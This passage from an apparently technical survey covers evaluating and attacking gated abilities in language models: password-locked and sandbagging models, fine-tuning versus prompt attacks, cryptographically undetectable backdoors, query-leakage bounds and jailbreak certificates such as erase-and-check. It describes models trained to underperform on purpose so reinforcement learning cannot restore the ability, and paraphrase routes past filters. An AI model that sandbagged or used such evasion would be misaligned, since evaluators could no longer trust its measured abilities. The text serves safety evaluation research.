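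The last row shows Niyigaba and colleagues' own method, which trains a few parameters at selected attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text. It selects heads whose activity becomes less connected to that of related heads when a model underperforms. The method did far better than ordinary fine-tuning on the password-locked models, which shows that the result can depend heavily on which parameters are trained.

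Too few demonstrations may explain part of the conflict with the earlier studies. Niyigaba and colleagues compared budgets of as few as 4 and 16 demonstrations in their other experiments, while Greenblatt and colleagues needed several hundred for multiple-choice questions. The runs also varied widely. Fine-tuning all the weights of the password-locked base model gave a standard deviation of 17 points, so a low score from a single run is weak evidence that an ability is absent.

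### Tampering as a forecast of prompt attacks

Che and colleagues tested the relation between fine-tuning and prompting on a larger scale. They used eight unlearning methods to suppress knowledge of hazardous biology in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved the model at eight stages of each method. Adding one published model gave them 65 models. They then ran five prompt attacks and six kinds of tampering on each model, where tampering includes fine-tuning, changing hidden states and removing some weights.

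For each model, the researchers took the better result from two fine-tuning attacks, one that trained an adapter and one that trained all the weights. Fine-tuning recovered at least as much of the withheld behaviour as the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. A harder test compared it with a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, which most of the researchers could not access. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65 models.

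In these results, a short fine-tuning attack on an unlearned version of this model usually recovers at least as much as the prompt attacks that people have tried. This is an empirical pattern, not a mathematical bound, because one training run is only one strategy and the best prompt may recover more. For the same reason, attacks on a local copy of LOCKET set no limit on what chat users could recover.

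The 65 models are also not independent tests, because they come from eight methods applied to one original model. Even if the regularity held for eight independent methods, the upper bound on the share of methods where it fails would be 31%.

When the estimate holds, it can be very loose. Representation rerouting, the technique behind Circuit Breakers, lowered the biology score from 70% to 26%, close to what guessing would score. The best prompt attack raised it to 28% and the best tampering attack to 66%. An evaluator can take the 66% as a warning but can't tell from it whether a better prompt would reach 30% or 60%. Nasr and colleagues' complete success against Circuit Breakers suggests that the warning deserves some weight, although they attacked a model that refuses requests, not one that had unlearned biology.

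Tampering attacks can help predict which gates are weaker, which is a different task from finding a cautious limit. Che and colleagues found that the success of attacks that alter hidden states, remove weights or fine-tune on unrelated encyclopaedia text correlated with the success of prompt attacks. The last two also correlated with the success of the Institute's private attack, though more weakly. Adding tampering results to prompt results improved forecasts of the worst prompt attack. When the forecast used four attacks, the correlation between forecast and outcome rose from 0.77 to 0.83.

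The evidence is thinner for refusals than for unlearning. Che and colleagues tested nine versions of the same Llama model, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to beat prompting, but they found no clear sign that the two sets of results correlate reliably, and nine models are too few to settle the question. Results from Cascade, a private multi-turn attack, did correlate well with the tampering results.

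Fine-tuning did worse than prompting even on the original Llama model, which had nothing to recover. The best prompt attack raised its biology score from 70% to 75%, while the best tampering attack raised it only to 71%. A prompt was also the stronger method on the password-locked Mistral models, another setting outside the unlearning tests. An evaluator should therefore run both methods and report the higher result.

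### Recovery or teaching

Fine-tuning can also give a model an ability it never had. Its score then rises even though the gate concealed nothing. This may not matter for the attack itself, since an attacker who wants exploit code can use a newly taught skill as well as a recovered one. It does matter for the stress test, because no prompt could have brought out an ability the model did not have.

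Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, showed how easily recovered performance can be confused with other gains from training. *Sandbagging* means concealing an ability during a test. One team prepared five models, two of them password-locked, and another team tried to tell which were hiding something. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task fully recovered the hidden performance of both locked models. But one of them, Oak, gained 35 percentage points on a set of hacking puzzles where the password raised its score by only 13. The formula for recovered capability gives a recovery of about 270%, which means that much of the gain can't have come from removing the lock.

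Training also improved models that were withholding nothing. One of them gained ten points on hard science questions, and the investigators wrongly continued to suspect it. On noughts and crosses, training took most models close to 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and the model only had to repeat the demonstrated moves. The investigators also kept whichever stage of training scored highest on the test, which favours lucky results. After 80 hours with training allowed, they had classified two of the five models correctly.

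The remedy is a *control model* that never had the withheld ability. The evaluator gives it the same demonstrations and the same training, and compares the two at several sizes of training set. If S_locked(n) and S_control(n) are the scores after n demonstrations, the recovery that teaching doesn't explain is

$$
G(n) = \frac{S_{\text{locked}}(n) - S_{\text{control}}(n)}{S_{\text{ceiling}} - S_{\text{floor}}}
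$$

Suppose both models start at 10% and the password raises the locked model to 60%. After four demonstrations the locked model scores 50% and the control 14%, so G is 0.72 and most of the ability was hidden. After 4,000 demonstrations both score 58% and G is zero, because the control has learned the task. A test at 4,000 alone would have shown only that the task is teachable. The evaluator should record computing time in the same way, since many passes over one example can take longer than a single pass over a hundred.

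Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer a way to express this difference in bits. Their measure adds up how much worse the model predicted each training answer, just before learning from it, than the finished model predicts new answers:

$$
\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\big]
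$$

The loss ℓ is the number of bits needed to encode the correct answer y_i using the model's predictions at that point, and L_test is the average loss of the finished model θ* on new questions. A model that guesses among four options needs 2 bits per answer. Suppose training reduces this to 0.5. If a locked model's loss stays at 2 bits for four examples and then falls straight to 0.5, the sum is 4 × 1.5 = 6 bits. If a control improves steadily over 2,000 examples, its average excess is 0.75 bits and the sum is 1,500. Six bits are too few to describe a body of knowledge, so the fine-tuning probably selected knowledge the locked model already had.

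The measure depends on the training method and the order of the examples, so the locked model and its control must go through identical training. Learning the required answer format also adds some bits at the start, whether or not the model has the ability.

A good control is often unavailable. If the model learned the withheld skill during its original training on trillions of words, a developer would have to train a second large model without the material that taught it. An older model with a similar starting score is a cheaper substitute, but it may learn more slowly in general, and the comparison would then overstate how much skill the gate conceals.

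Another approach is to train on material that can't teach the skill. Encyclopaedia articles on other subjects contain little virology, so any virology knowledge that appears after training on them was probably there already. Greenblatt and colleagues saw this kind of effect by accident on two of their four tasks, where a little training on the weak model's answers raised the locked model's score slightly above what those answers could have taught it. This approach still needs a control, because such training can also raise the score of a model that isn't locked. In Taylor and colleagues' study, one coding demonstration raised an unlocked model's score on a set of reasoning puzzles by ten points.

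Some developers also want to prevent a model from being taught an ability later. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) sets the goal of releasing a model that can't acquire a chosen ability from later training on clean, separate data. It also notes that someone without access to a safeguarded model's weights can use the outputs it allows as training data to bring out harmful abilities.

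### When training misses what is there

A fine-tuning test can also fail to recover an ability that the model has, as happened with Oak. Oak withheld its ability only on the hacking puzzles, and demonstrations from other tasks did almost nothing to restore it. Cedar, the other locked model, underperformed broadly, and a demonstration from nearly any task improved its performance on the rest. The investigators had no time to train on tasks that used tools, as the hacking puzzles did, so they concluded that Oak wasn't withholding anything. So training won't always transfer between topics as easily as it did in the 2024 study. If the gate is narrow, the demonstrations have to come from the withheld task itself.

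General training against refusals also failed. In Taylor and colleagues' tests, the refusals disappeared but performance on most tasks fell. This training had worked on password-locked models in earlier studies, but those studies had often used examples much closer to the test.

Reinforcement learning can fail if the model never tries the successful actions. A common version gives each attempt in a group of N a weight

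$$
A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}
$$

where r_i is the attempt's reward, and r̄ and σ_r are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training then makes attempts with positive weights more likely. When every attempt fails, all the rewards are equal and there is nothing to learn from. If each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of success, a group of eight has only about a 0.8% chance of containing a success.

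To exploit this, Jang and colleagues trained reasoning models to deliberately underperform on biosecurity or AI research tasks. Reinforcement learning then failed to restore the ability, although the models still did well on related tasks. Fine-tuning on harmless worked examples restored it quickly. Reinforcement learning had largely removed the 2024 locks, but those locked models imitated a weaker model and so sometimes succeeded by accident.

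Demonstrations are thus the safer method where good ones exist. For an ability beyond what people or other models can demonstrate, the evaluator has only weak demonstrations and a score, the least reliable combination in these studies. She can at least measure how much her procedure misses, using the password-locked models that Greenblatt et al. designed for this purpose. She locks a known ability in a copy of the model and checks how much of it colleagues can recover without the password, much as she would plant a weakness to test a prompt search.

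### A key in the arrangement of the weights

All these locks leave the withheld ability in weights that any prompt can reach. Some newer designs control access with something other than learned behaviour. In *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026), a key at the start of the prompt selects an adapter that reveals private data, and every other input goes to a defended adapter. Keys with a missing last letter or an invisible extra character failed in all 253 trials of each kind. Exact matching stops these near-misses from working, but someone who holds all the files could attach the revealing adapter without the key.

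*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel et al., 2026) proposes *Tiered Language Models*, whose weights a developer could publish in full. The public gets an ordinary model, but anyone with the key can rearrange the same weights into a model with extra abilities. The key is a list of swaps between attention heads in different layers and between individual neurons in different layers, which together move about 5% of the weights. For a model with 650 million parameters, the key takes up about 13 kilobytes.

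Rearranging the weights of an existing model damages it. When El Feghali and colleagues swapped 5% of the weights in Qwen-3-8B, its MMLU score fell from 74.7% to 50.8%, so they trained both arrangements from scratch, in two stages.

1. Both arrangements learn from public text. The movable weights learn only from the keyed arrangement's errors, while the other weights learn from both. The public arrangement can't adjust the movable weights, so it learns to depend on them less.
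2. The keyed arrangement learns the private material. Only the movable weights change, and a penalty keeps the public model's behaviour close to what it was.

If θ stands for the weights, K(θ) for the same weights after the swaps and θ₀ for their values after the first stage, the quantity to minimise in the second stage is

$$
\mathbb{E}_{\text{private}}\big[-\log p_{K(\theta)}(y \mid x)\big] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{public}}\big[\text{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]
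$$

The KL term measures how far the public model's predictions have drifted, and β sets the penalty for drift.

In ordinary use, the keyed and public versions of the model differed clearly. The keyed version learned Spanish, while the public one did not improve at it. After training on instructions, the keyed version won more than 85% of comparisons on an instruction-following test, and the public version won about 15%. A smaller model, with 180 million parameters, memorised 400 invented biographies and recalled every detail with the key but none without it.

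El Feghali and colleagues ran three attacks on the biographies. In the fine-tuning attack, the attacker has no key but has half of the biographies, trains the public model on them and asks it about the other half. They compared three starting points: an ordinary model, a tiered model before it learned any private material, and the tiered model with all 400 biographies behind the key. All three memorised the available half at a similar rate, and none recalled any of the rest exactly, even after 100 passes.

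This experiment is well controlled. The people in the biographies don't share professions, hobbies or salaries, so training on one half can't teach a model the other half, and the two control models had never learned the missing facts. But the experiment lacks a comparison with a lock known to be weak, such as a password-locked model trained on the same biographies, which would show whether this attack can recover memorised facts at all. El Feghali and colleagues contrast their results with earlier ones on password-locked models, but those concerned skills such as coding, where one demonstration can bring back the whole skill. Spanish and instruction-following are closer to those skills than to memorised facts. For Spanish, an evaluator could test whether the public model learns the language from fewer examples than a control does.

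The second attack applied part of the key. Across 100 random selections of swaps at each size, recall stayed near zero until the attacker had more than 90% of them. The third attack tried to identify the movable weights by their magnitude. It partly succeeded, with an F1 score of 54%, but didn't reveal which parts to swap.

Other attacks may do better. Because the keyed arrangement also handles ordinary English well, while a wrong arrangement damages the model, an attacker might be able to score guesses at the key on public text without any private material. El Feghali and colleagues acknowledge not covering structured searches for the permutation or attacks that analyse the model's internal activity. They offer no proof of security, and their results come from models hundreds of times smaller than those developers gate today.

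### Making training itself expensive

A developer may also publish weights that are costly to fine-tune. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, define the strength of such a lock by comparing an original model f with its locked version g. If C(f → p) is the least computing time in which any strategy brings f to performance p on a new task, the lock has factor κ when

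$$
C(g \to p) \ \ge\ \kappa\, C(f \to p)
$$

for every task and every p. The definition assumes that the attacker knows exactly how the lock works. Like worst-case leakage, it ranges over every possible strategy, so experiments can only estimate κ for the strategies they try.

Their lock, DLR-Lock, makes a model much harder to train while keeping it practical to run. It replaces each of the model's large processing blocks with a chain of more than 140 thin layers that computes nearly the same thing. A model that only answers questions can discard each layer's results once the next layer has used them. Training needs those results again to work out how each weight should change, so it has to store or recompute far more when there are more layers.

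The locked version of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model needed 4.8 times as much training text to reach its best result as the original needed to match it. It also used a third more computation for each word fragment, because it had to recompute discarded results, so it needed 6.4 times as much computation overall. Measured computing time was 109 times as long, but Sakamoto and colleagues note that this overstates the difference for an attacker with well-optimised software. The locked model never matched the original's best result. The lock also affects legitimate users, because it lowered the MMLU score from 40.3% to 36.8% and made harmless fine-tuning require just as much extra computation.

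Neither using adapters nor freezing the new layers brought the compute needed for fine-tuning back down. An attacker can convert the chains back into ordinary blocks, using about as much compute as it took to make the lock. That may deter someone with one task in mind, but a group can share the expense, and anyone who publishes the converted model removes the lock for everyone.

Multiplying the cost of fine-tuning also gives little protection when the original cost is tiny. If a single demonstration and a dollar of computing open a password lock, adding DLR-Lock raises the price to only 109 dollars. DLR-Lock therefore can't make a weak gate secure, and it has no key of its own. It leaves the model's answers almost unchanged, so a prompt that worked on the original will usually work on the locked version.

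Such a lock also makes fine-tuning unreliable as a stress test. Fine-tuning the locked version recovers less of the withheld behaviour for the same effort, while prompts work as well as before, so the regularity that Che and colleagues found would probably not hold. An evaluator who wants to know what behaviour prompts might elicit should fine-tune the original model before the developer applies the lock. To measure leakage from the published weights, she has to attack the locked version and include the effort of converting it back.

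## What can be proved about a gate

Attacks by prompt, by hand or by fine-tuning can show that worst-case leakage is at least a certain amount. Establishing an upper limit requires a proof that covers every attacker in the class, including those who use methods nobody has thought of yet. A few such proofs exist. Some bound what an evaluator can learn from a model's answers, and others bound what an attacker can obtain, often by the same reasoning.

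### What an evaluator cannot learn by asking

In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) studies a model with a hidden switch. Inputs in a *trigger set* turn the switch on and cause unsafe behaviour. On all other inputs, the model behaves exactly like a safe one. For a gate, the trigger set contains every prompt that opens it, whether with a valid key or through a weakness.

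Let ε be the probability that a test prompt is a trigger, and δ the probability that a prompt in real use is one. Attackers look for triggers, so δ can be far larger than ε. Let L be the extra harm a trigger causes, on a scale from 0 to 1. The evaluator sends m random test prompts and has to estimate the average harm in real use.

The proof imagines that a coin toss has given her either the safe model or the one with the switch.

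1. Each test prompt misses the trigger set with probability at least 1 − ε, so all m miss with probability at least (1 − ε)^m. The two models then give the same answers.
2. In that case her results contain no information about which model she has, and any guess is wrong half the time.
3. The harm in use differs between the models by at least δL. If her estimate is closer to the wrong value, it is off by at least half of that.

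Multiplying these together gives

$$
\text{expected error} \ \ge\ \frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m
$$

The true limit is twice as high, because even the best compromise, halfway between the two values, is off by δL/2 whichever model she has.

Suppose ε is one in a million and she sends 10,000 prompts. Her chance of meeting a trigger is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1%. The other 99% of such tests produce the same record as a perfect gate. If attackers know a trigger and use it in every prompt, δ = 1, and with L = 1 her expected error is at least 0.25 by Srivastava's formula and 0.5 by the sharper one. She would need about three million prompts for a 95% chance of meeting a trigger, by the rule of three.

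An evaluator may do no better by adapting her prompts to the answers. Srivastava shows this by scattering the triggers with a *hash function*, which assigns every possible input a fixed but random-looking number between 0 and 1. Inputs with numbers below ε are triggers. If the evaluator doesn't know the function, each new prompt has a chance ε of being a trigger, however she chooses it, because she learns nothing from her failures about the numbers of other inputs. Her chance of finding a trigger in m prompts is at most mε, which is again 1% in the example.

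The same calculation protects the gate. For chat users who don't know the hash function and have B queries,

$$
W(C_{\text{chat}}, B) \ \le\ B\varepsilon
$$

This is an upper bound on worst-case leakage over all adaptive strategies, if the probability includes the random choice of function. It becomes useless at a million queries, which attackers who share results can easily reach.

The corresponding bound on the evaluator's error, (εL/4)(1 − mε), is much weaker than the one for random testing, at about one in four million in the example. Scattered triggers are as rare in use as in tests, so the harm the evaluator overlooks is tiny on average. The proof also requires prompts in use to be spread over far more inputs than the evaluator can try, a condition Srivastava doesn't state. If every user sent the same prompt, the evaluator could send it too and learn the answer.

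Users can meet triggers often while an adaptive evaluator never does only if they have information she lacks. Srivastava gives them the secret of a *trapdoor one-way function*, a function f that is easy to compute but hard to reverse without the secret. Each input consists of a request x and a code π, and the switch turns on when f(π) = x. Anyone with the secret can work out the right code for any request, so every prompt in use can be a trigger. Someone who guesses the code has a 2^−n chance of being right when x is n bits long. This is close to an ideal gate, with a new password for every request.

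The proof requires that the evaluator cannot compute f herself. Otherwise she could pick any code π, calculate x = f(π) and send the pair. Srivastava states this condition, which limits the result to chat access, since the model's weights must contain f. The proof also has a gap, because "one-way" means only that f is hard to reverse for a randomly chosen value. Particular pairs may still be easy to find. For example, RSA, the best-known candidate, raises π to a fixed power, so f(1) = 1 whatever the secret is, and the pair (1, 1) opens the gate.

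Srivastava notes that these are worst-case constructions and that ordinary models need not resemble them. Trained gates differ in at least two ways. They leak by degrees, since many prompts have an elicitation probability between 0 and 1, whereas the proofs assume that a non-trigger gives no sign of the hidden behaviour. Their triggers also resemble one another, which is why a password in brackets opened a lock trained on the plain password. Both properties help evaluators and attackers alike to find leaks faster than the theorems allow, so a developer can't quote Bε for a trained lock.

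### Locks built from cryptography

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company secretly keeps the ability to get any application approved by changing a few of its details. A developer who openly withholds a behaviour can use the same construction.

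The construction by Goldwasser and colleagues relies on *digital signatures*. The owner of a secret signing key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly sign a new message, even after seeing many signed ones. The construction treats one part of the classifier's input as a message and another part as its signature. A signature check runs alongside the original classifier and determines the output when the signature is valid.

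"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that without the signing key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, and it holds even for someone who can read the weights. This removes the flaw in the trapdoor gate, because being able to run the check doesn't help anyone pass it. Examples of valid inputs don't help either, a property the paper calls *non-replicability*.

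To apply this to a gate, write g for the gated system and f for the locked model that answers when there is no valid signature. Until an attacker forges a signature, g and f give him the same answers, so

$$
W_g(C, B) \ \le\ W_f(C, B) + \Pr[\text{forgery}]
$$

Cryptography makes the last term negligible. Even a trillion guesses at a 128-bit secret have only about a 3 in 10^27 chance of success. But the proof does not limit W_f, the chance of getting the behaviour out of the locked model without any signature. If f is a capable model that has learned to refuse, a reworded request may get the behaviour without passing the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues likewise describe their guarantee as comparative, since the original classifier may have its own weaknesses.

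W_f is reliably small only if f cannot do the task, for instance because it is a separate, weaker network. The developer then has to train and run two models, and someone with both sets of weights can delete the check, as they can with Khan's scrambling code.

The theorem therefore implies that an auditor who suspects a hidden behaviour cannot find it with any feasible amount of prompting. It also gives a developer reason to trust the key, but it does not cover jailbreaks.

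An auditor who can read the weights might notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues' other construction prevents this in some simple networks whose first layer is made of random numbers. The company trains the network honestly and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient algorithm can then tell the network from an untampered one, even with all the weights and training data, unless it can solve problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. But the company activates the backdoor by adding the same secret pattern to every input, so one observed example reveals the key.

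*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended undetectability to a large class of deep networks. The distributions of tampered networks and untampered ones nearly coincide, so even an observer with unlimited computing power could not reliably tell them apart. The backdoor makes very different inputs produce unusually similar outputs, which is very different from unlocking a skill in a language model.

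Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that anyone can rebuild a network at a similar size so that gradient descent never changes its weights. Recovery by fine-tuning may still be possible, because the theorem covers only gradient steps on the rebuilt network's own weights, and an attacker can add new weights or alter many at once.

The main cryptographic construction for transformers, the architecture behind most language models, comes from Draguns and colleagues (2024). According to Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), they compile cryptographic primitives directly into the weights. They claim that the backdoor is *unelicitable*, meaning that nobody without the secret can find an input that triggers it, even with full access to the model. If a developer put an existing skill behind such a backdoor, the inequality above would still apply, and other inputs might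 bring out the same skill without passing the check.

### Why training cannot install such a lock

Developers make password-locked models by training on examples, rather than by writing a cryptographic check into the weights by hand. Kaneko proves that training on labelled examples cannot produce such a check. Suppose that training on m examples, labelled as valid or invalid keys, gives a model that correctly classifies keys it was not trained on. The training procedure is then a way of learning the rule from m examples, and anyone else with m examples can run it. Training therefore cannot install a rule that no efficient method can learn.

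Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the rule had the form

$$
V_w(x) = 1 \ \text{ if } \ (w_1x_1 + \dots + w_{16}x_{16}) \bmod 1024 \ \ge\ 512
$$

with secret weights w. In the easy version, one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, so the rule depends on a single secret position. In the hard version, all the weights are random. Kaneko trained one copy of each model to give a fixed response to valid sequences, and another to work out the rule from labelled examples.

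| Rule | Accuracy of the model with the lock | Accuracy of the model that reconstructs the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Sixteen random weights | 50–51% | 48–51% |

These results are for new sequences, after training on 10,000 valid ones, and guessing would score 50%. With the hard rule, the locked models still scored 82–87% on their own training examples, so they had memorised many of them without learning the rule. The rule was secret in both cases, and secrecy alone did not make it hard to reconstruct. With only 16 numbers, the hard version resists this kind of training but isn't necessarily secure against every other algorithm.

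A password like SudoLM's can still be hard to guess under the theorem. The rule "the prompt contains this string" is simple to learn from valid examples, since each of them contains the string, but an outsider has none. Training on labels alone can't give a developer a lock that accepts a different, unforgeable code from each customer, because anyone who collected enough codes could learn to recognise valid ones.

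An attacker with the weights may not need to collect labelled examples. In another experiment, the trigger was a set of up to ten secret strings that all had to appear in the prompt. An existing search method used the weights to look for strings that made the locked response more likely, and the model's reactions then served as labels. This was enough to reconstruct rules with up to eight strings, though it usually took about three times as many examples as true labels would have. With ten strings, most runs failed. The search was given the exact response it was trying to produce, which might not be available for a real gate.

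### Information leaked per query

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, treat each reply as a noisy message about an unknown, T, that the attacker wants to learn. T may be a hidden system prompt, a text that the model has unlearned, or whether an attack succeeds. Z is everything the reply reveals, such as its words, the token probabilities or the visible reasoning. The *mutual information* I(Z;T) is the average number of bits by which seeing Z reduces the attacker's uncertainty about T. This quantity is zero if a refusal looks the same whatever T is.

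With η as the probability of failure that the attacker will accept, their lower bound on the number of queries is

$$
N \ \ge\ \frac{\log_2(1/\eta)}{I(Z;T)}
$$

For an η of 1%, the numerator is 6.6 bits. An attacker would need about 660 queries if each leaked a hundredth of a bit, and 66 if each leaked a tenth.

This formula is wrong as a strict theorem. If T is the answer to a yes-or-no question and the reply states it, I(Z;T) is at most one bit and one query is enough to learn T, but the formula gives seven. It works better as a scaling law for weak, noisy signals, where halving the leakage roughly doubles the number of queries, though the constant is somewhat uncertain.

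A sounder bound exists for an attacker who has to reconstruct an entire key. If all K possible keys are equally likely, *Fano's inequality*, a standard result that Kaneko and Baldwin also use, gives

$$
\Pr[\text{key found in } N \text{ queries}] \ \le\ \frac{N \cdot I_{\max} + 1}{\log_2 K}
$$

where I_max is the most that any prompt can reveal in one reply. SudoLM's key of ten random tokens contains about 150 bits. If no reply can leak more than 0.01 bits, then 1,000 queries find the key with a probability of at most 7%, however cleverly the attacker adapts. At 0.1 bits the limit rises to 67%. The difficulty is that I_max covers every possible prompt, and one prompt that makes the model recite its key reveals all 150 bits. Nobody can calculate this maximum for a large language model, just as nobody can calculate the one that randomised response requires.

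Kaneko and Baldwin measured the relationship on seven models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of Llama 4. Depending on the model, they tried to extract a system prompt, get a harmful answer or recover an unlearned article. Two of the attack methods, GCG and PAIR, adapted to the replies, while a third kept paraphrasing the request. Each attack could use up to 2,000 queries. They varied what the attacker could see and trained a small network to estimate I(Z;T) in each case.

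Attackers who saw only the answer needed about 1,000 queries. Access to token probabilities reduced this to about 100, and access to visible reasoning reduced it to a few dozen. When the researchers plotted queries against leakage on logarithmic scales, the adaptive attacks gave slopes between −0.97 and −1.03, close to the −1 that the scaling law predicts. Paraphrasing gave slopes between −0.32 and 0.26 because it did not use the extra information.

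Token probabilities help an attacker by showing which requests the model came close to answering. Reasoning can reveal even more, such as which part of a request led to the refusal. Making the answers less random reduced the leakage and made attacks harder.

MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from the researchers' university, suggests that providers treat leakage as a budget and allow fewer queries when they show more in each reply. This is sensible, but a limit on each account doesn't limit a group that shares its results. The estimates of I(Z;T) also come from methods designed to give lower bounds. MBZUAI calls them conservative, but they are risky for a provider to rely on, because underestimating the leakage means overestimating how many queries an attacker needs.

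The theory also fits attempts to extract a hidden system prompt better than it fits jailbreaks. Learning the prompt is the attacker's goal, but an attacker who learns that his jailbreak will fail still has to find one that works, and the bound gives no estimate of how long that will take.

### Certificates for small edits

A *certificate* is a proof that no change within a stated set can alter a system's decision. *Randomised smoothing*, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed for images in 2019, adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the most common label. A small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't overturn a large majority. For noise with standard deviation σ and two possible labels, the label is safe within a distance of

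$$
R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)
$$

where p is the share of noisy copies that receive it and Φ^(−1) is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution. If p is 97.7%, then R = 2σ. Goldwasser and colleagues show that smoothing can also neutralise backdoors that work by small changes, but a malicious trainer who knows the radius can plant one that needs a larger change.

As *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out, this method doesn't carry over directly to language, because a prompt consists of discrete tokens and there is no such thing as a slightly noisy word. SmoothLLM, an adaptation for prompts, instead changes random characters in N copies and takes a majority vote on whether the model's responses amount to a jailbreak. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the probability that the defence holds as

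$$
\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}
$$

where α is the probability that one altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. For ten copies and an α of 0.8, the defence holds 99.4% of the time. For an α of 0.4 it holds only 37% of the time, so voting helps only when most altered copies fail.

To calculate α, the certificate assumes that the attacker's added text stops working completely once k characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds, because the attack's success rate falls gradually as more characters change. It replaces the assumption with a measured failure probability, so the guarantee is more realistic but depends on the attacks used to measure that probability. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) analyses smoothing defences in general. Even an accurate certificate of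 this type covers only one submission. If each submission draws new random changes, an attacker who sends the same prompt 1,000 times against a defence that holds 99.4% of the time has a 99.8% chance of getting through at least once.

*Erase-and-check* gives a certificate that needs no assumption about how attacks behave. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, designed it for attacks that add tokens to a harmful request, such as the suffixes that GCG generates. The method uses a filter that classifies text as harmful or safe. The simplest version, with a limit d of 20 tokens, works as follows.

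1. An attacker takes a harmful request P that the filter would flag and adds a suffix α of seven tokens, chosen to make the filter pass it.
2. The system runs the filter on the whole prompt, P + α. Suppose the filter passes it.
3. The system erases the last token and runs the filter again, then erases another, and so on up to 20 tokens.
4. After seven erasures, the remaining text is exactly P. The filter flags it, and the system blocks the prompt.

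The wording of the suffix makes no difference, because the system always reaches P as long as the suffix has at most d tokens. On any set of harmful requests H, therefore,

$$
\mathbb{E}_{P \sim H}\big[\text{erase-and-check}(P+\alpha)\big] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{P \sim H}\big[\text{filter}(P)\big] \quad \text{for every } \alpha \text{ with } |\alpha| \le d
$$

where each function is 1 for harmful and 0 for safe. An evaluator only has to test the filter on plain requests to get a guarantee against every possible suffix, of which there are about 10^90 with 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000.

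Kumar and colleagues certified 92% of 520 harmful requests with Llama 2 as the filter, and all 120 harmful requests in a test set with DistilBERT, a small classifier they trained for the purpose. GCG suffixes of 20 tokens got every harmful request past the DistilBERT filter when the erasing step was omitted, so the guarantee is a real gain. The DistilBERT result is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a miss rate of up to 2.5% on new requests of the same kind. The Llama 2 filter's answers are partly random, so its 92% is an average per submission, and an attacker may benefit from resubmitting.

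The same argument covers tokens added elsewhere, but it requires increasingly many filter runs. The table shows the number of runs for a 100-token prompt and the share of harmless prompts that the DistilBERT version of the filter let through in Kumar and colleagues' tests.

| Where the attacker adds tokens | Most tokens added | Filter runs | Harmless prompts passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the end | 20 | 21 | at least 98% |
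| In one block anywhere | 20 | about 1,800 | 98.3% |
| Scattered anywhere | 6 | about 1.3 billion | 99.2% |

Even on the shorter prompts in the tests, the scattered version took 28 seconds per prompt. False alarms may also be more common on security work than in the tests, because the harmless prompts came from ChatGPT and were not chosen to resemble dual-use requests. If a defender asks for "ransomware detection rules", erasing the last two words leaves "ransomware", which the filter may flag.

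The certificate does not cover paraphrase, because the proof assumes that the attacker's prompt contains P unchanged. Suppose the filter flags "Write an exploit for this flaw", and the attacker sends "Turn this bug report into a working demonstration". Erasing parts of the second sentence cannot produce the first. The system checks the new sentence and its shortened forms, and if the filter passes them all, the system accepts the prompt. Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the request itself for future work.

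A certificate for paraphrase would need a precise definition of which sentences count as paraphrases and a way of covering all of them. This is possible for synonyms from a fixed list, but real attackers also change the framing, the language or the task. The 92% is therefore a bound only for attackers who can add up to 20 tokens at the end of a listed request, and it doesn't apply to what the Amazon researchers or the UK AI Security Institute could do with their own wording.

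### What access to the model's internals can add

An evaluator with white-box access can look for the hidden switch in the model's internal activity instead of waiting for a bad answer. Srivastava assumes that she has a probe that reports whether the switch is on. Its *quality* γ is its sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, so a perfect probe has a γ of 1 and a coin toss has 0. The correction for an imperfect judge then turns the share of real prompts that the probe flags into an estimate of the share that are triggers. To estimate the average harm within t, with a probability of error of at most η, Srivastava's theorem asks for

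$$
m \ \ge\ \frac{18}{\gamma^2 t^2}\,\ln\frac{12}{\eta}
$$

prompts from real use and as many from the evaluation. With a γ of 0.8, a t of one percentage point and an η of 5%, that is about 1.5 million of each.

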